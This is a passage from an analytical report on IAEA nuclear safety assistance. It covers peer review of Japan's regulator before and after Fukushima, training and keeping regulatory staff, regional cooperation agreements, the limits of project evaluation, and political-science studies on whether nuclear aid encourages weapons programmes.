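Defenders of peer review can fairly argue that Japan ignored good advice. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said in 2016 that the 2007 mission had raised a problem with inspections and that Japan had never acted on it. In June 2011, The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* noted that IAEA experts were calling for an independent regulator and clear roles, and said Japan had received the same advice in 2007. The article was right about the roles but overstated the earlier advice on independence, since the 2007 team thought NISA was independent enough.

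The IAEA's study of the accident also warns against hindsight, which makes events look more predictable than they were. That is a good reason not to blame the team for failing to foresee a particular tsunami. IRRS reviewers assess regulators, and calculating the height of sea walls is not part of their job. But the warning doesn't excuse the team's mild response to the missing rules on severe accidents, because the team had recorded that gap in 2007. A firmer recommendation might still have changed nothing by 2011, because governments change nuclear laws slowly.

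A further defence is that the IAEA has never presented the service as an inspection or an audit. In 2007 it described the service as a way for regulators to learn from each other, and officials might be less open with reviewers who could punish them. But a minister who tells the public that foreign experts have approved the country's regulator is treating the review as an audit, and a favourable summary makes this easy.

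After Fukushima, the IAEA added questions about the accident's lessons to its reviews of all countries with nuclear power plants. Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which received 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions from its 2016 review. One complaint was that inspectors could not go wherever they wanted in a plant. Japan then redesigned its inspection system to secure their access and sent inspectors to train with the US regulator, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. A follow-up team visited in January 2020, and an IAEA official said Japan had made "quite significant improvement".

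This is the best evidence here that a review can lead to change, though by then Japan also had a new regulator and a public that had lived through three meltdowns. No follow-up took place between the 2007 review and the accident. Agreeing on a date for the second visit before the first one begins would be a simple improvement. Latvia asked for its follow-up in January 2022, nearly three years before the team returned, so its officials knew well in advance that their work would be checked. But a government that volunteers for a second review would probably have made most of the recommended changes anyway.

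## Training, keeping and sharing regulatory staff

Foreign reviewers can tell a government to hire more inspectors, but it may find nobody qualified. Many poor countries have few people who understand radiation protection, and hospitals, power companies and foreign employers also want to hire them. The IAEA responds mainly by training more people. It keeps good records of how many it trains but knows much less about how many still work for a regulator five years later.

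### Fellowships, visits and courses

A fellowship sends a university graduate or a technician abroad for up to a year, mainly to learn on the job. A scientific visit is a shorter trip for senior staff, according to the IAEA's *How to participate*. In 2024 the Technical Cooperation Programme supported 1,098 fellows and 685 scientific visitors, and another 3,710 people attended its training courses, by the IAEA's count. More than half of the fellows came from Africa. Malawi, one of the countries that received a linear accelerator, sent 35 fellows and visitors, more than any other African country.

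The number of fellows has not grown much. It averaged 956 a year from 2000 to 2004 and 1,073 a year from 2009 to 2014, according to two IAEA surveys. Meanwhile, the agency's membership rose from 145 in 2008 to 177 in 2024, so each member now gets fewer fellowships on average.

The number of regulators among these people is hard to determine because the IAEA's 2024 tables sort trainees by country and sex but not by employer. A fellow may be an inspector, a cancer specialist or a plant breeder. If regulators' share of fellowships matched safety's share of spending in 2010 (about 18%), they would have received about 200 of the 1,098. But safety projects also train hospital staff, so the real number could well be lower.

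Some courses are only for regulators. In 2023 and 2024 the IAEA held regional courses in Buenos Aires, Rabat and Accra that taught new regulators how to assess a licence application, inspect a site and enforce the rules. In July 2024 the IAEA also started a school that helps officials write a national policy on radiation safety. The school held a session for English-speaking African countries in April 2025. Six months later, foreign reviewers told Kenya for the second time that it needed such a policy.

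Other courses deal with one kind of user or train people to teach. Jamaica hosted a national course on regulating radiotherapy in February 2025. The agency trained people in Botswana and the Philippines to run their own radiation protection courses. Training local teachers is probably the cheapest way to reach hospital and factory staff, who far outnumber the places on any international course.

### The postgraduate course

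The IAEA's most substantial training for new regulators is its postgraduate course in radiation protection, which lasts 21 to 26 weeks. It covers the physics and biology of radiation, medical and industrial uses, emergencies, and the legal framework. Each participant also works on a problem from their own country. Argentina hosted the first course in 1981, and more than 2,000 people from 120 countries have taken it since, according to the IAEA. Young professionals who have recently joined a regulatory body get priority.

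Between July 2024 and June 2025 the course ran in Argentina, Ghana, Greece, Jordan, Malaysia and Morocco. The 77 courses held up to 2015 that the IAEA evaluated had about 18 participants each. If each of the six countries ran one course of that size, they produced about 110 graduates that year. Of the 103 recent graduates who answered a survey one year after the course, 51 worked for a regulator. At that rate, the six courses would produce about 55 trained regulatory staff a year, or about one every two years for each of the 120 countries.

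How long staff stay matters as much as how many are trained. A country that gets one graduate every two years and keeps each for ten will have about five at any time. If they leave after three years, it will have one or two. The regulator could make up for this by sending more people on the course, but it would need more than three times as many places. Shorter courses and on-the-job training add to these numbers, though the people who take them can leave too.

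### Where the graduates go

The evaluation of the postgraduate course is the best available evidence on retention, and its results look encouraging. In Africa, most graduates who responded had come from a regulatory body and still worked for one. Five years after the course, 72% of respondents across all regions had organised or taught training.

But the survey probably missed many of the people who had left. Only 646 of 1,404 graduates answered, including more than two thirds of those contacted within five years of the course but only 38% of those who had taken it before 2011. The IAEA could not reach some graduates partly because their work email addresses were out of date, and inspectors who leave a regulator usually lose that account. The agency also surveyed each group only once, so it could not follow the same people from job to job.

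In the survey, more respondents worked as radiation protection officers after the course than before it. These officers are in charge of radiation safety for an employer, such as a hospital. Some respondents may have moved from a regulator to an organisation it regulates, but others had added the duties to their existing job, so the figures do not show how many changed employers.

A country loses less when an inspector leaves the regulator to work for a user of radiation at home than when the inspector emigrates. A former inspector who runs radiation safety at a large hospital may prevent more accidents there than by visiting once a year. But if all the country's experts work for the users, nobody competent is left to check them. In a country preparing for its first nuclear power plant, the plant's future operator can also recruit from the regulator, just when the regulator needs more staff.

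Promotion also takes people away from inspection. Among respondents who took the course before 2011, the share who were managers or senior managers rose from about 15% before the course to 54% when they answered the survey. The IAEA thinks the course helped but accepts that part of the rise is normal career progress. Someone who graduated in 1990, for example, had 26 years to get promoted. A regulator benefits from managers who understand radiation, but it then needs new inspectors to replace them.

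Countries can lose regulatory staff very quickly. Bangladesh lost nearly all the inspectors it hired in 2015, and turnover also set back countries in the Model Project. Richer countries worry about losing staff too. In April 2026 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety listed an ageing workforce and the difficulty of attracting and keeping qualified staff among their main common problems. They said that regulators need stable funding to attract and keep staff, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026).

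A shortage of staff may also keep countries out of peer review. Eleven of the convention's 98 parties did not attend the 2026 meeting in Vienna, and 13 submitted no national report. Benin, Liberia, Madagascar and Mali neither attended nor submitted a report. None of them has a nuclear power plant, so they may have given the meeting low priority. But a regulator with four employees would struggle to write a long report even if it wanted to take part.

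### Pay, bonds and fees

The most direct remedy is to exempt the regulator from the civil service pay scale so that it can compete with hospitals and power companies for staff. The United Arab Emirates could afford to recruit experienced foreigners, but a poor country's finance ministry may object to paying an inspector twice as much as a doctor. Higher pay could also just move the shortage to hospitals. If a country has only eight medical physicists and the regulator hires three, its cancer patients may be worse off.

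A cheaper option is a service bond, in which the trainee agrees before going abroad to work for the regulator for a fixed time afterwards or repay the cost of the training. This should at least guarantee some return on a six-month course. But many people will leave when the bond ends, a rich employer can pay it off, and a government will find it hard to collect from someone who has emigrated. A very long bond may also put off the candidates with the best alternatives.

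Regulators can also charge the users they license, which gives them some income that doesn't depend on the annual budget. In a small country, these fees won't raise much. If each of Jamaica's roughly 500 facilities paid the top registration fee, the total would be about 160,000 US dollars, enough for a few professional salaries. Many of those facilities were still unlicensed in 2025. Fees give a regulator a reason to find unlicensed dentists, but also a reason not to close the licensees that pay it the most.

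There is little evidence on which of these remedies works best. Stable public funding with modest fees on top seems the safest choice for a small regulator, perhaps with a bond of two or three years for expensive training abroad.

Graduates of the postgraduate course wanted it to be formally recognised in their home countries. Some training centres work with universities to award academic credit for it. This makes the course more attractive and may help graduates get promoted, but a qualification that other employers recognise also makes it easier for them to leave. A government would be unwise to withhold the credit for that reason, because doing so would annoy the staff it most wants to keep.

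Regulators can also limit the damage when staff leave. If an inspector keeps the list of radiation sources on a personal laptop, the country may lose track of them when the inspector resigns. The IAEA offers regulators a common software system, RAIS+, for their licences, inspections and source inventories, so a new inspector who is still learning the job can find out which hospitals to visit. The agency set up a group of specialists in January 2025 to help install the system, and 17 countries, including Benin, Togo and Zambia, received online support.

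### Keeping track of fellows

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, found that the IAEA did not systematically track its former fellows. The agency had surveyed two groups of them in 2005. The number of fellows was also uncertain. The report put the figure at about 1,600 fellowships a year, while the IAEA later counted 993 that started in 2009, probably because the two used different definitions.

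The IAEA has since surveyed fellows more often. Its 2005 survey covered people whose fellowships took place between 2001 and 2004, and in a third survey it asked what fellowships had done for the fellows' home institutions and countries. The IAEA says it began collecting feedback through surveys in 2011. In 2017 it invited everyone who had held one of the 6,435 fellowships from 2009 to 2014 to complete an online survey.

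This is better than asking two groups once, but it still falls well short of tracking people over time. Someone whose fellowship began in 2009 would not have been surveyed until 2017, and could have changed jobs several times by then. The postgraduate course has a better system, with questionnaires after one, three and five years. The IAEA also hopes to survey the same people more than once, which would show when they leave and where they go.

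The IAEA could use its radiation safety database to track how many of the regulatory staff it has trained still work for their regulator. National officials already update the database, and the agency consults it before supplying a radiation source. Officials could add the number of staff trained and the number who remain, which regulators could report from their payrolls. Unlike a survey, these figures would include people who don't reply.

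### AFRA, ARCAL and RCA

Countries with too few specialists can also share them. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Side Events*, an announcement for the agency's September 2026 conference, lists four regional agreements under the Technical Cooperation Programme: AFRA for Africa, ARCAL for Latin America and the Caribbean, RCA for Asia and the Pacific, and ARASIA for Arab states in Asia. The agreements cover nuclear science in general, so regulation competes for attention with cancer care, crops and water.

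AFRA took effect in April 1990 for five years, and its members renewed it five times. In 2020 they replaced it with an agreement that has no end date, but governments had to join again. Only ten governments had joined by August 2021, according to *African Continental Nuclear Institutions* (Van Wyk, Turianskyi and Bosman, 2021). Ghana, Morocco and Algeria were among them, but South Africa, which has the continent's only operating nuclear power plant, was not. AFRA has helped upgrade 40 radiotherapy centres in 18 countries.

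AFRA's most useful contribution to safety may be a system for burying disused radiation sources in narrow boreholes, which it developed with South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation. A country with a few dozen old sources could hardly justify designing its own disposal site, but without one the sources may end up in a store room or a car park, as they did in Thailand. The IAEA now helps countries that want to build these boreholes.

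ARCAL dates from 1984 and has about twenty members. Argentina's six-month postgraduate course, taught in Spanish, is a good example of a service shared in the region, though it began three years before ARCAL. Few of Argentina's neighbours could have filled such a course with their own staff. Argentina had held it 29 times by 2010.

RCA, the oldest of the three, began in 1972 and has 22 members, including Australia, China, India and Japan as well as Laos and Nepal. The Malaysian Nuclear Agency has been a regional training centre since 2000, according to the IAEA. One of its postgraduate courses included participants from Thailand, an RCA member, and a radiation safety inspector from Yemen, which is outside RCA.

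The agreements depend mainly on regional projects that the IAEA funds and on members that let neighbouring countries use their laboratories and classrooms. In 2024 the Technical Cooperation Fund budgeted €8.0 million for regional projects in Latin America and the Caribbean, about a third of its €23.5 million for the region. Only part of the €8.0 million would have gone to safety. The IAEA valued in-kind support from 58 members, such as free services and equipment, at €0.3 million for the whole programme, but this figure probably leaves out much of the time that hosts' staff spend on visitors.

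A few countries in each region host a large share of the fellows and scientific visitors. The table shows where they went in 2024, in all fields.

| Region | Fellows and visitors sent | Fellows and visitors hosted | Three largest hosts | Their share of hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 699 | 418 | Morocco, South Africa, Ghana | 57% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 528 | 438 | China, South Korea, Thailand | 46% |
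| Latin America and the Caribbean | 211 | 101 | Brazil, Mexico, Argentina | 61% |

All three regions sent more people than they hosted. Much of the rest of the training took place in Europe, which hosted 781 people and sent 345. Training nearer home means cheaper flights and can also be more relevant. A Ghanaian inspector may find Morocco's regulator, which has had to work with a limited budget, easier to copy than a large French or German authority.

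### The African regulators' forum

African regulators also have their own organisation, the Forum of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies in Africa, which was founded in March 2009 and had 34 members in 2021. It holds workshops on topics such as the control of radioactive sources and safety in uranium mining, and its plan for 2021 and 2022 included a survey of the radioactive material in its members' countries. The IAEA signed a cooperation agreement with the forum in 2013 and gives it technical and administrative support.

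AFRA mainly promotes nuclear techniques, though it also works on safety, while the forum brings together only the people who regulate those techniques. This is useful for someone who runs a tiny regulator inside a health ministry and may have no colleague in the country who understands the job. For example, a regulator in Malawi that has received its first application for an accelerator could ask its counterpart in Ghana or Kenya how it handled one.

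The forum has the same shortages it is supposed to relieve. Van Wyk and colleagues report that its plan for 2016 to 2021 listed limited money, a lack of skilled staff and poor coordination with AFRA among its problems. Thirty-four regulators that are short of inspectors cannot fix the shortage just by lending inspectors to each other. The forum can spread what the stronger members know, but somebody has to pay for the time their staff spend away from their own work.

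### What neighbours can share

Pooling a service saves most when its fixed costs are high and a country needs it only occasionally, as with dose measurement. Radiation workers wear small badges that record their exposure, and a laboratory reads the badges about once a month. A country with 200 such workers can send its badges to a neighbour instead of buying the equipment and keeping someone trained to use it. The IAEA has begun to compile a worldwide directory of organisations that offer this and similar services.

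The obvious risk is that a host drops out. Syria held ten postgraduate courses up to 2010 but none of the later ones in the IAEA's evaluation, presumably because of the civil war that began in 2011. Jordan has since become a host. Belarus, which teaches the course in Russian, was not among the six hosts in 2024–25. It may not have had a course due that year, but an inspector from Tajikistan who speaks no English would have had to wait or find another course. The IAEA could reduce this risk by keeping at least two centres for each major language.

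Stronger members could also use their position to promote their own industries. A country that trains its neighbours' inspectors may hope that those neighbours will later buy its equipment or hire its consultants. This is less of a worry than when a reactor seller trains its customer's regulator, because the host usually has no particular sale at stake. The IAEA also bases the postgraduate course on its own safety standards, which limits how far a host can teach its national rules instead.

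The bigger limitation is legal. A neighbour's expert can check the shielding calculations for a treatment room and join the inspection, but only the national regulator can license the room or order the hospital to close it. Governments could in principle give a regional body these powers, but they would have to accept foreign officials ordering their hospitals to close treatment rooms, and the body would have to work under different laws and courts in each country.

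Even a very small country therefore needs a few people of its own who can judge outside advice and act on it. Two would be the minimum, since one may be on a six-month course in Accra when a hospital reports a missing radioactive source.

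## What evaluations of technical cooperation can and cannot show

A safety project is meant to work in steps. The IAEA pays for help, people learn the job, a regulatory body starts work, its inspectors visit hospitals and factories, and the visits prevent accidents. Jamaica, whose regulator the IAEA supported for years, shows how much evidence exists for each step.

| Step | Evidence from Jamaica | What remains unknown |
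|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Eight IAEA projects, with costs in the agency's accounts | Whether the money bought what Jamaica most needed |
| People trained | Eleven regulators by October 2020 | How many still work there |
| Regulator created | At work since September 2017 | Whether Jamaica would have created it anyway |
| Inspections done | Just over half of radiation users authorised by April 2025 | How many users an inspector has visited, and what they changed afterwards |
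| Accidents avoided | None | Almost everything |

The IAEA knows what it paid and whom it trained because its own staff arrange the contracts and courses. To learn what happened afterwards, it depends on Jamaica's records. The published figures cover authorisations but not inspections, so a dentist counted in them could have held a licence for years without being inspected.

Evaluators cannot count the accidents that a regulator prevented, and serious accidents are too rare for yearly counts to show whether safety has improved. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of a serious accident with a lost radioactive source, and a project halves that chance. The chance of ten years without such an accident would rise from about 90% to about 95%, so an accident-free decade would give a donor almost no evidence that the project worked.

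Even a comparison of many countries could miss a real reduction in accidents. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1% per country per year without the project and half that with it. Over ten years, 45 countries with the project would average about 2.3 accidents, and 45 similar countries without it would average 4.5. But about a quarter of the time, the countries with the project would have at least as many accidents as the others by chance. The 1% is invented, and not knowing the true figure makes the problem worse. Counting lost radioactive sources instead would not help, because better inventories reveal more losses.

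Inspection coverage would be a better yearly measure. A regulator could report what share of its category 1 and 2 sources an inspector had seen in the past year at the address in the register, and outsiders could check a random sample. The abandoned machine in Goiânia would have been recorded as a missed inspection long before anyone took it apart.

The IAEA's project criteria are less specific. *TC Programme Quality Criteria* (2020) quotes a 2002 strategy under which a good project either produces a "tangible socio-economic benefit" or supports an "enabling environment" for nuclear technology, such as safety infrastructure. It is reasonable not to expect an economic return from a regulator, but a safety project could meet this criterion by helping to set up a regulatory body, regardless of what that body then did.

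### GAO's two reviews

The US Government Accountability Office has reviewed the Technical Cooperation Programme twice, mostly out of concern about weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997) found that most of the IAEA evaluations, internal audits and project files it reviewed did not assess the programme's impact. The IAEA had no criteria for judging whether the programme was succeeding.

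The IAEA adopted 12 performance measures in 2002, and GAO found in 2009 that the agency had not revised them since. The IAEA reported that in 2006 it had met or exceeded six, missed one and been unable to measure another. It gave no assessment of the other four. When GAO asked for the data behind these results, IAEA officials declined to provide them.

Even meeting all 12 measures would have shown little about how countries benefited from the projects. One measure was the number of new partnerships with development organisations, and it had no target. Another was whether more members were paying their full share of the Technical Cooperation Fund. GAO wanted the IAEA to measure those benefits, and suggested counting additional cancer patients treated or new nuclear safety regulations issued.

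IAEA officials agreed that the measures were out of date, but said that governments often could not supply reliable figures on the problem they wanted to solve. The agency's internal auditor had found in 2007 that almost half of the measures in a sample of projects had no baseline, meaning a starting figure, and that half had no target. Without a count of a country's inspections before a project, for example, evaluators cannot tell whether inspections increased.

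The IAEA also did not systematically check two, three or five years after a project ended to see whether its results had lasted. It did consider whether results would last when designing projects, but a government that promises to pay inspectors may later fail to do so. For radiation sources, even five years may be too soon to check, since the clinic in Goiânia lost control of its machine 14 years after it was licensed.

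GAO criticised the programme for aiding rich countries. In 2007, 13 countries that the UN classed as high-income, including Israel, Portugal and Saudi Arabia, received about $3.8 million, or 4% of the programme's spending. The IAEA had no policy for deciding when a country should stop receiving aid. Its officials replied that richer members could share their expertise with neighbours through regional projects, and that the programme's benefits kept countries involved in the agency, including in safeguards.

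Those are fair reasons to keep richer countries in the programme, and cutting them off would have saved little. But the IAEA's stated goal is for countries to become technically and financially self-reliant, and without a test for self-reliance, the agency cannot easily tell which countries have achieved it. It could apply such a test one field at a time, so that a country might stop receiving help with radiotherapy while still getting help with its regulator.

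GAO had also intended to assess how much the programme contributed to the safety and security of nuclear installations worldwide. Its staff chose a sample of projects and asked to interview the IAEA officials who oversaw them. The IAEA did not make the officials available, and GAO dropped the question.

The refusal doesn't show that the projects were failing. The IAEA answers to all its members, and may not have wanted to set a precedent by opening its files to one country's auditors, even though that country paid about a quarter of the programme's budget. The interviews probably would not have shown whether the projects were failing either, because GAO picked the projects by judgement instead of at random, and the officials would have been describing their own work. Still, GAO had the staff and the motive to examine safety aid closely, and it could not reach a conclusion.

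### The IAEA's own evaluators

The IAEA's Office of Internal Oversight Services is better placed to question the agency's staff. Its director reports to the Director General but also has direct access to the Board of Governors. The office's evaluation team has six permanent staff, according to UNEG's *Institution Background*, a profile from the network of UN evaluation units. That is very few for an agency that supports about 150 countries and territories.

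The office cannot visit every country, so it selects some for reviews that combine an audit with an evaluation. The IAEA's *2022 Internal Audit, Management Services and Investigations Report* (2023) describes these reviews for Bangladesh, Kuwait, Mongolia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam, which had received about €20 million in support during the review period. The evaluators asked whether the help matched national priorities, whether the projects were well designed and how far they achieved results. They made 11 recommendations for individual countries' programmes and four that applied more widely.

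The office chose these countries partly for the size of their programmes, their risks and whether their projects were progressing or delayed. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the results do not describe the average country. The reviews also carry no ratings, so a donor cannot use them to see whether the programme is improving from year to year.

Its audit did rate the division responsible for the safety of nuclear installations "some improvement needed", the second best of four ratings. The auditors found that the division did not manage risk systematically and its projects used different management tools, though they regarded both as agency-wide problems. The rating covered the division's management, not the safety of any reactor. Governments can ignore advice even from a well-run division, as many did with advice from the IAEA's radiation protection teams before 1994.

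The office's 2025 evaluation of technical cooperation came closer to measuring effects. It covered human health in Europe and Central Asia, and the EU welcomed its finding that several countries treated more patients after installing modern radiotherapy equipment. GAO had asked for this kind of measure 16 years earlier. The number of patients treated is much more informative than the number of machines delivered, but it doesn't show how many patients survived or how many would have received treatment elsewhere.

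The evaluators also found that some countries had trouble maintaining the equipment. The Australian Embassy in Vienna's *TACC* (2025), a statement to the Board's technical cooperation committee, noted high maintenance costs and a lack of local service companies. A rise in patient numbers could therefore be temporary. The EU asked the IAEA to improve the quality and usefulness of its project reports, so the old weakness in reporting remained.

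None of this is much evidence about regulators. An evaluator of a cancer project starts with useful data because hospitals routinely count their patients, but a new regulator may have no record of what happened before it existed.

### What the external auditor found

India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the IAEA's external auditor, examined 611 technical cooperation projects in health, water, the marine environment and radiation technology as part of its audit of the IAEA's accounts for 2024. This part of the audit did not cover safety projects because they fall under another programme.

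At the end of 2023, 274 of the projects (45%) were waiting to be closed, including seven that had started in 2014. The auditor blamed late equipment, unfinished training, open purchase orders and frequent changes of project manager. Of 12 projects that apparently should have ended between 2017 and 2021, four were rated in their reports as having achieved their outcome, six as delayed and one as "other", while one had no proper rating. Overdue projects will look worse than average, so a donor can't infer the success rate of all projects from this group.

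Technical officers' workloads may explain part of the weak follow-up. Eight officers were each responsible for more than 50 projects, and one had 83. The IAEA pointed out that projects differ in complexity and that it assigns officers by expertise. Even so, an officer with 83 projects will have little time to follow up on those that have ended.

The auditor also found that the IAEA lacked details on what completed projects had achieved in spreading technology. In 2009, IAEA officials told GAO that a new computer system, the Programme Cycle Management Framework, would eventually collect information on results. Fifteen years later, the IAEA was still updating that system to assess ratings of results and require an explanation for delays. The auditor urged it to speed up the work.

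The EU (2026) noted that the number of evaluation recommendations still "in progress" had fallen by nearly half in a year. This suggests that the IAEA takes its evaluators seriously, though closing a recommendation about project reports does not by itself improve a project.

### Payment and spending rates

The attainment rate in the IAEA's financial reporting covers payments into the Technical Cooperation Fund. It rose from 75% in 2003 to 96% in 2007, according to GAO. The increase was good for the budget, but it doesn't show whether the money went to useful projects.

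The implementation rate is the share of a budget that the IAEA has spent or committed. For the operating part of the regular budget, it was 98.2% in 2024, and the EU (2026) put it at 99.8% for 2025. A low rate can be a useful warning that projects are stuck, but a high rate doesn't show whether the money did any good.

Suppose a safety project has a budget of €200,000, with €150,000 for radiation detectors and €50,000 for help drafting a law. If the IAEA buys the detectors and pays for the drafting help, the project's rate of budget use could reach 100% even if parliament never takes up the law. If cheaper detectors save the agency €40,000, the rate falls to 80%. An official under pressure to raise the rate would have good reason to order equipment in December and postpone the slow work of recruiting inspectors.

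The auditor's unqualified opinion on the accounts has a similar limit. It gives donors the assurance they need that the financial statements present the IAEA's finances fairly, but it does not cover whether the inspectors the agency trained have stayed in their jobs or left to work in hospitals.

### The missing comparison

Even a good measure of results would not show what would have happened without the project. The share of Model Project countries with a radiation law rose between 1999 and 2003, but some of those countries would have passed one anyway. The attacks of September 2001 made governments more worried about radioactive material, and countries preparing to join the European Union had to adopt its radiation protection rules.

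The participants are hard to compare with similar countries that received no help, because the IAEA had invited every member with known weaknesses. Countries outside the IAEA don't make good comparisons either, because many were very small, very poor or at war.

Researchers could get around this by comparing countries that joined the Model Project at different times. Most of the original 52 countries joined by 1996, and another 29 had asked to join by the end of 2000. For about four years, researchers can use the later group to estimate what would have happened in the earlier one without the project. They would record whether each country had a radiation law, an independent regulator and regulations in force in every year from about 1990. They should take the dates from official gazettes, since the IAEA probably kept better records on countries already in the project.

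In an invented example, 30% of the early group had a law in 1995 and 65% in 2000, while the share in the later group rose from 50% to 60%. The early group gained 35 percentage points and the later group 10, so the project's estimated effect is 25 points. This method, called difference in differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the project.

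That assumption may well be wrong. The IAEA first approached countries with known weaknesses, which had more room to improve than later entrants such as China, Hungary and Turkey. Governments that accepted quickly in 1996 may also have been planning a law before anyone offered to help. Both factors would make the project look more effective than it was. Researchers could check by comparing how quickly early and later entrants were passing laws before 1996. If the early entrants were already faster, the estimate would be too high.

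Other errors would push the estimate down. The later group could still get advice and training from the IAEA before it joined, so the estimate would compare more help with less help. Laws also take years to pass, and some of the early group's gains would have come after 2000, when the later group was no longer a clean comparison. The ten or so countries that joined last could extend the comparison by two or three years, but that is a very small group.

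The groups are also small, with 52 countries in one and 29 in the other, so a gap of 20 percentage points in the share with a law could easily be due to chance. The study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one. It also could not separate the effect of the IAEA's help from that of its condition on radiation sources, because countries in the project received the help and had to meet the condition.

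Despite these problems, the study would be worth doing. It would cost little compared with the $43.3 million the IAEA spent on the Model Project, and even a rough estimate would be better than crediting the project with every law passed while it ran.

A new project could produce much better evidence if the IAEA planned for it. When more governments want help than the agency can serve in the first year, it could draw lots among those that are equally ready to decide which start first, and start the rest two years later. Before the draw, inspectors from other countries would visit the same number of randomly chosen hospitals and factories in each country and check whether every radioactive source was licensed and in its proper place. They would repeat the visits just before the second group started.

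Governments may dislike leaving their place in the queue to chance, and the IAEA should exempt any country facing an urgent danger, such as an abandoned radiotherapy machine. But countries already wait for help when the IAEA approves a project without money to pay for it. The wait usually ends when a donor chooses to fund the project, so the countries that get help first may be the ones most likely to improve anyway.

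## Did nuclear assistance buy restraint or spread weapons capability?

Political scientists have identified, year by year, which countries tried to build nuclear weapons, so they can test whether countries that received more nuclear assistance were more or less likely to try. If the Atoms for Peace bargain worked as intended, the countries that received the most assistance should at least not have been the most likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect of assistance on safety is harder to measure because nobody can count the accidents that a regulator prevented.

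### Fuel cycle projects

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested whether the IAEA's own aid bought restraint or spread weapons capability. Earlier research on nuclear assistance had overlooked the agency's Technical Cooperation Programme, although it was the most widely available source of such assistance. Brown and Kaplow used data on the programme's projects since 1972 that concerned the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to disposing of used fuel).

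The fuel cycle group is fairly broad. According to Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?*, it includes nuclear engineering but not waste management. A project in this group can help a weapons programme without involving anything secret. Officials at US national laboratories told GAO that even aid in fields the IAEA does not treat as sensitive could teach people to handle radioactive materials and understand their chemistry. Brown and Kaplow hypothesise that such skills make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more tempting.

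Consistent with the hypothesis, Brown and Kaplow found that countries that received fuel cycle projects were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

Brown and Kaplow's finding does not extend to the rest of the IAEA's aid, such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and training for radiation inspectors. It therefore gives donors little reason to worry about funding radiotherapy machines and the people who regulate them.

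The fuel cycle result is harder to interpret because a government that had already decided to build a bomb would have good reason to ask the IAEA for fuel cycle training. Getmansky cites Brown and Kaplow as showing that countries with weapons programmes use more technical cooperation.

Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing weapons activity in one year with projects from earlier years, so that help requested in 1981 isn't counted as a cause of a weapons programme that began in 1980. The comparison would still mislead them if a leader formed the intention to build weapons in 1975, spent five years acquiring skills, and took the first step that historians can detect in 1980.

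Even if the causation runs in reverse, and governments sought IAEA projects because they already wanted weapons, the agency would still have helped any government that used those projects to prepare for a weapons programme.

### Help from other governments

Most nuclear technology has reached countries through deals with other governments, and the evidence on these deals is more divided. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, made countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig made a narrower claim about "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing).

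If Kroenig is right, suppliers can refuse a short list of items and go on training physicists. If Fuhrmann is right, the training also adds to the risk of proliferation, and suppliers would have to reconsider nearly everything they offer. Brown and Kaplow's result falls between the two. It covers much more than Kroenig's list but leaves out help for hospitals and farms.

Philipp Bleek, who ran similar tests, found support for neither claim. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) reports that in some of Bleek's models, countries that got civil nuclear help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe help could have this effect and suspected the models had left out some other factor. He may be right, but the same suspicion should then apply to the studies that found the opposite.

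Governments seem to have provided nuclear assistance more to strengthen relations with particular countries than to reward restraint. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little support for the idea that nonproliferation explained who received help.

### Power reactors

Signed agreements are also a rough measure of assistance. Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, pointed out in 2017 that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller looked at reactors instead of agreements and concluded that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons.

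He listed 28 countries that had power reactors finished or under construction by 2009 and had never pursued nuclear weapons, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys. An energy programme came before a weapons programme in only five countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began, and scholars still argue about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

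In the raw figures from 1954 to 2000, countries that were building or running a reactor started a weapons programme in 0.51% of years, compared with 0.20% for other countries. But the countries with reactors also tended to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without a power station. When Miller allowed for industry and income, having a reactor raised the odds of starting a programme by about 40%, an effect that could easily be due to chance. Having an industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine models, energy programmes were associated with lower odds of pursuing weapons, though none of the nine results was statistically significant.

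Miller suggests two reasons why a reactor might hold a government back from building weapons, the first being that it attracts attention. A country with an energy programme buys equipment from foreign companies, has large buildings that intelligence agencies can watch, and usually has to admit inspectors. Iraq had no energy programme, which made its weapons work easier to hide. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme there and expected that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to make a bomb in the 1990s. But Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work.

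The second reason is that a country with nuclear power stations has more to lose from sanctions. Thirty-one countries were running nuclear power plants when Miller wrote, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that depends on imported fuel has to consider whether sanctions over a weapons programme would cause power shortages.

Both reasons are plausible, but Miller counted only 17 countries that had pursued nuclear weapons since 1954. Any study of the subject, including Brown and Kaplow's, has the same problem of few cases. Before he adjusted for income and industry, one of his models showed a possible link between reactors and weapons programmes, but dropping Iran alone made that link much weaker. He also left out research reactors, such as the one behind India's 1974 test.

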